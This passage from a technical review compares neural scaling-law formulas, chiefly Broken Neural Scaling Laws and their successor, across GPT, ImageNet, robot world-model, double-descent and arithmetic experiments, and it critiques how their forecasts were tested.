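The plots based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, have barely enough points to fit a one-break BNSL. GPT-3 came in eight sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted the seven smallest, one more than the number of constants in the function, and held out the largest, which is more than ten times the size of the next one.

They present these plots as examples of tasks on which seven points are enough, and say that many other tasks would need considerably more because results vary too much between seeds. This explanation is plausible, but it means the printed plots can't show how often the method works. If a method came close by luck on one task in five, a researcher with 40 tasks could still expect eight good-looking plots. A fair test would choose the tasks before looking at the held-out results, for example by measuring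 the variation between seeds at small scales.

The longest forecast is of GPT-4's loss when predicting OpenAI's internal code. GPT-4 is the only held-out point, and it used more than 100,000 times as much training compute as the largest run in the fit. The result is good evidence that this loss is predictable over a very wide range of compute, but weak evidence for BNSL in particular, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already predicted the same loss with a power law plus a constant (M2).

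Even when a rival formula and an error score are available, the difference in error between BNSL and the rival may be too small to matter. The vision-transformer comparison tests BNSL against M3 on ImageNet, with training compute on the x-axis and only the best network at each level of compute included.

| Test | M3 error | BNSL error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 examples per class | 0.0147 ± 0.0066 | 0.0088 ± 0.0051 |
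| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.0057 ± 0.0034 | 0.0054 ± 0.0035 |

BNSL's advantage on the fine-tuned networks is 0.0003, less than a tenth of either margin. If the true error rate were 10 percent, both forecasts would typically miss by less than 0.06 percentage points, so this result is a tie. The 10-example result favours BNSL more clearly, but the difference of 0.0059 is still about the size of the margins, so a few different held-out points could change the ranking.

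### BNSL and its rivals on robot world models

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) provides the error scores and rival formulas that most of these tests lack. The study trained world models for robots, which predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. The models predict features, which are the numbers a separate, fixed network uses to summarise each image.

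The team trained eight model sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 types of robot. They measured the average gap between predicted and actual features over nine steps. One set of test scenes came from DROID, a collection of recordings of a real robot arm, and the other from RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. The team fitted four formulas to results from models with up to 2 billion parameters and scored the formulas on 33 checkpoints of the 4-billion and 8-billion models.

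| Formula | Constants | DROID error (thousandths) | RoboCasa error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order power law | 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| BNSL, one break | 6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified Neural Scaling Law, one break | 19 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| M2 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

BNSL came second on both sets, behind the second-order power law and with about half the error of M2. The second-order power law is L = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C), where L is the loss (the prediction error), C is compute and E is the floor. Its exponent changes linearly with ln C, so on logarithmic axes the loss above the floor follows a parabola instead of a straight line. BNSL's forecasts were still very good. The two best formulas put the floor at about 0.2 for DROID and 0.17 for RoboCasa, so BNSL missed by about 1 percent of the loss or less.

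The fitted constants show why BNSL did well without finding a real break. On RoboCasa, the fitted break lies at 2.6 × 10^36 operations, while the largest training run used 9.5 × 10^22. The break is also extremely gentle, with a change of slope in the tens of thousands. Within the range of the data, the long approach to this distant break approximates a steady curve, which the second-order law describes with two fewer constants. A fitted break location is therefore not a reliable forecast of where a model's behaviour will change.

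Some features of the study make the ranking less certain. Zholus and colleagues write in their main text that they fitted every formula to the best results at each level of compute, but in an appendix they describe fitting BNSL and the Unified Neural Scaling Law to all 47 checkpoints of the smaller models. If they fitted the two power laws only to the best results, the formulas were not all fitted to the same data. They also chose the second-order law because it did best on the held-out models, so its score may be slightly inflated. A forecast for a model larger than 8 billion parameters would be a cleaner test.

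The forecasts may also extend only a short way beyond the fitted data. One training step of the 8-billion model takes 3.8 times as much compute as one of the 2-billion model, so if both trained for the same number of steps, the largest held-out run used less than four times the compute of the largest fitted one. The comparison covers only prediction error. In a simulated task where the robot had to push an object, no model succeeded until training compute reached about 10^22 operations, and Zholus and colleagues did not test whether any of the four formulas could have predicted that jump.

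## Curves that reverse or bend sharply

M4 is often close behind BNSL on curves that fall steadily, but BNSL should have a clearer advantage on shapes that the older formulas cannot produce. One such shape is double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. Another is a curve with an inflection point, where the slope stops getting steeper and starts getting gentler, or the reverse. For example, error that stays high, drops quickly and then levels off has an inflection point on linear axes.

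### Why error can rise with scale

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained networks of many sizes and found that test error peaks at the size where a network can barely fit its training set. Their informal explanation is that a network of this size has essentially one way to fit the data, so fitting any wrong labels distorts everything else it has learned. A larger network has many ways to fit the same data, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with little harm. Adding wrong labels makes the peak higher, but the peak also appeared on some datasets where the team had added none.

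More training data moves the peak towards larger networks, because fitting more examples requires a larger network. As a result, extra data can make a network of fixed size worse. In one translation experiment, some networks had a higher test loss with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000.

Double descent is uncommon in the settings where forecasts are most valuable. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers. They suggest that regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, may be the reason. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their translation networks for 80,000 steps without dropout, a common form of regularisation. A formula whose curve can reverse is therefore useful for some experiments,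 but may be unnecessary for many large training runs.

### What M1 to M4 cannot describe

None of M1, M2, M3 and M4 can reverse direction. A smooth curve can reverse only where its slope is zero. The slope of M1 and M2 is βk·x^(k−1), which is never zero for positive x, and M3's slope is never zero either. M4 gives x as a function of y, so each error occurs at only one scale, but a curve that falls and rises again has the same error at two scales.

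At an inflection point, the second derivative (the rate at which the slope changes) switches sign. For M1 and M2 it is βk(k−1)·x^(k−2), which stays positive because k is negative. M3's also stays positive.

M4 can have an inflection point. With α = 1, β = 1, k = −2, a floor of 0.25 and a guessing level of 0.75, it becomes y = 0.25 + 0.5/(1 + x²). The error starts at 0.75, falls fastest at the inflection point near x = 0.58, where it is 0.625, and levels off towards 0.25. A one-break BNSL gives the same curve with a = 0.25, b = 0.5, c₀ = 0, c₁ = 2, d₁ = 1 and f₁ = 0.5. An inflection point is therefore a reason to prefer BNSL to M1, M2 or M3, but not to M4.

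A BNSL curve can change direction at most once per break, so one that falls, rises and falls again needs at least two breaks.

### The double-descent tests

Caballero and colleagues tested BNSL on two double-descent curves that Nakkiran and colleagues had measured with translation transformers. The first curve plots test loss against network width, and its fit uses two breaks. The second keeps the network fixed and increases the number of training examples, and one break is enough to fit it. Caballero and colleagues describe both forecasts as accurate but report no error scores.

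They add that plotting the number of parameters instead of width would give the same result, because the two are proportional. In a transformer, however, many of the parameters grow with the square of the width. The conclusion still roughly holds, because replacing x with a power of x only rescales BNSL's constants.

Lee and colleagues later tried their Bayesian method on double descent too, and reported scores for 16 curves. The average error was 0.047 for BNSL, 0.091 for M4 and 0.034 for their own method. BNSL's lead over M4 is larger here than on the typical vision task, as expected from the argument about reversals.

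They also describe a common way for BNSL to fail. If the fitted points end while the error is rising, BNSL predicts that it will rise forever, because the data contain no sign of the second descent. If the points end before the rise begins, the forecast misses the rise.

The peak in test error occurs where the network just manages to fit its training set, so training error approaching zero is a reason to expect a peak nearby, even if the test curve shows no sign of one. BNSL does not use this information.

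### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues tested a curve with a sharp bend by training a small transformer, with one block and two attention heads, to add four-digit numbers. They varied the training set from 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged results over more than 1,000 random seeds at each size. Each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so each point on the curve could take roughly 2,000 processor-hours.

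The curve breaks at about 415 examples, where one power law changes to a steeper one. BNSL predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included some points well past the break, at 720 examples or more (1.7 times the break's location). The forecast extended only to 1,008 examples, 1.4 times as many as 720.

Caballero and colleagues say that other formulas cannot describe the addition task because its curve has an inflection point. M4 can describe such a curve, but they report no M4 fit for this task, so the test doesn't show whether BNSL predicts addition better than M4 would.

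They then used a simulation to test how much of the difficulty came from noise. They treated the fitted BNSL as the true curve, generated noiseless points from it, and fitted BNSL to those points. This imitates averaging over infinitely many seeds, and it favours BNSL because the true curve has exactly the form being fitted. The forecast was still accurate only when the fitted points reached at least 415 examples, almost exactly the location of the break.

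The earlier worked example helps explain why. A tenth of the way to the break, the drop was 0.25 percent for the gentle break and five parts in a trillion for the sharp one (f₁ = 0.1). If single runs vary by 1 percent, averaging 16 of them reduces the noise to 0.25 percent, the size of the gentle break's drop, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Reducing it to the size of the sharp break's drop would take about 4 × 10^18 runs. With f₁ = 0.06, the drop would be smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so even noise-free points would not show the break.

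No amount of averaging lets a researcher predict a sharp break well beyond the fitted data. Caballero and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though they say only that no method "currently" exists. A long-range BNSL forecast depends on the assumption that no such break occurs in the extrapolated range, which the fit cannot test.

### Why some benchmark forecasts failed

Caballero and colleagues use this limit to explain their poor forecasts on some Caltech101 and BIG-Bench tasks. They think the fitted points on these tasks end near or before a break and are too few for the fitting routine to tell a real break from noise. They reached this explanation "from eyeballing" plots that included the held-out points, and they report no test of it.

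The Caltech101 scores give some support to both parts of the explanation. All five tasks on which BNSL's error exceeds 0.1 involve MLP-Mixers. M1's errors on these tasks are also high, between 0.08 and 0.14, which a break near the end of the fitted data could cause. But M1 beats BNSL on all five. Such a break should hurt both formulas, so BNSL's extra error may come from treating noise as a break.

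BNSL's errors on BIG-Bench are much smaller, at most about 1.1 percent. Its forecasts look poor there mainly because a simpler formula is sometimes more accurate. On one-shot unit conversion, for example, BNSL's error is 0.0107 and M3's is 0.0015.

Moving the cut to larger training sets and refitting would directly test whether a break near the cut caused the failure. If it did, BNSL's error should drop once enough fitted points lie beyond the break. If the error stays high, the cause is probably something else, such as noise or a poor choice of n. The benchmark curves end soon after the cut, so some may need additional training runs.

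### What the definition of "emergent" covers

Researchers often call an ability emergent when it seems to appear suddenly as models grow. Caballero and colleagues define emergent behaviour as any scaling curve with at least one break. They acknowledge that nearly all the curves in their paper are emergent by this definition. They give four-digit addition as an example of the most extreme cases, which combine a large change of slope with a very sharp break.

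The definition replaces a yes-or-no label with two measurable quantities, the size of the slope change and the sharpness of the break. Sharpness is especially useful because it determines how well one can anticipate the break from the earlier part of the curve.

However, the definition is too broad to pick out surprising abilities. It includes breaks where improvement slows, such as the loss deceleration that Mircea and colleagues measured. It also depends on the fit. The BNSL fitted to the RoboCasa results has a break far beyond any training run, so a smooth curve would count as emergent.

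The definition also doesn't explain what causes a break. Caballero and colleagues (2026) note that a sharp transition may reflect a real change in the network or may come from the metric. Suppose a model must get all four digits of an answer right to score a point, and its mistakes on the digits are independent. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 percent, its score rises from about 6 to 66 percent. BNSL can fit either curve, but the fit won't show whether the network changed abruptly or a steady improvement only looked abrupt because of the scoring rule.

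### Reversals in the Unified Neural Scaling Law

The Unified Neural Scaling Law (UNSL), the 2026 successor to BNSL, takes inputs such as model size, training-set size, training steps and learning rate. Its basic component is a BNSL with several inputs. A break in this formula is a boundary across all the inputs, so the number of training steps at which the break occurs can depend on model size.

UNSL also models reversals differently. Caballero and colleagues observed that reversals always seem to follow a sum of two opposing terms instead of a general break. With one input, the sum is

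y = b·x^(−c) + g·x^h

where the first term falls as x grows and the second rises. During long training, for instance, the first term could represent useful learning and the second overfitting.

This sum is a special case of a one-break BNSL. For example, y = 100/x + x/100 falls to 2 at x = 100 and then rises. Written as a BNSL, it has a = 0, b = 100, c₀ = 1, c₁ = −2, d₁ = 100 and f₁ = 0.5. A general BNSL could combine the same change of slope with any sharpness, which f₁ controls, but the sum fixes f₁ at 0.5.

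The restriction also means there is some warning before the reversal. At x = 10, a tenth of the way to the turning point, the rising term already adds 1 percent to the error, whereas a general break with f₁ = 0.1 and the same other constants would add only about two parts in 100 billion. If reversals do follow sums, a researcher has a better chance of foreseeing them than a sharp general break.

A two-term sum of this kind can produce a valley but not a peak, so it cannot describe all of double descent. Caballero and colleagues base their claim on overfitting and training settings such as the learning rate, and don't refit the translation curves from 2022.

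In their most direct test, they trained a small network while varying the learning rate, the spread of its starting weights and the number of training steps. They compared UNSL with a version that lacked the opposing terms but had the same number of constants. The opposing terms reduced the error on the fitted points by 8 percent, from 0.038 to 0.035, and the extrapolation error on the held-out points by 37 percent, from 0.081 to 0.051.

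The broader comparison covers 23 vision and 9 language tasks. It includes three reduced versions of UNSL (A1, A2 and A3), each adding to the one before.

| Formula | What it includes | Vision tasks won | Language tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only multi-input breaks | 2 (8.70%) | 0 |
| A2 | Adds an error floor and separate limits for individual inputs | 2 (8.70%) | 1 (11.11%) |
| A3 | Adds upper limits on error and opposing terms for training settings | 5 (21.74%) | 0 |
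| UNSL | Adds an opposing term for overfitting | 14 (60.87%) | 8 (88.89%) |

Neither the Chinchilla formula nor a variant of it for repeated data had the lowest error on any task. UNSL had a lower error than A1 on 19 of the 23 vision tasks and all 9 language tasks. A1 also lacks an error floor, so its poor results aren't due only to how it handles reversals. A3 is a better comparison for overfitting, and UNSL had a lower error than A3 on 16 of the 23 vision tasks. In eight of the language tasks, the models never repeat their training data, so there is no overfitting term and UNSL is identical to A3.

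Caballero and colleagues prove that A1, A2, A3 and UNSL have the same expressive power, so greater expressive power can't explain UNSL's better forecasts. With a limited number of constants, the formulas tend to produce different shapes, and UNSL's seem closer to how networks behave outside the fitted range.

This weakens one argument for the original BNSL. M4 fails on double descent because, unlike BNSL, it cannot represent a curve that reverses. But being able to represent a reversal doesn't mean that BNSL will extrapolate one correctly. Extra structure doesn't always help either, since UNSL predicted less accurately than BNSL on the robot world models.

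UNSL has the same difficulty with breaks beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues tested it on sparse parity, a task in which a network receives 40 bits and must determine whether an odd number of four particular bits are ones. The network isn't told which four matter, and any three of them give no information about the answer. The network's loss and error don't visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps.

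UNSL predicted held-out results on this task accurately, using averages over more than 100 seeds. But a noise-free simulation showed that forecasts beyond a break are accurate only if the fitted points lie close enough to it. The paper gives no general rule for how close they must be. In UNSL a break is a boundary across several inputs, so a tester may be able to approach it by changing whichever input requires the fewest resources, for instance by training a small network for longer. The forecast for a large network would then depend on fitting the shape of that boundary correctly.
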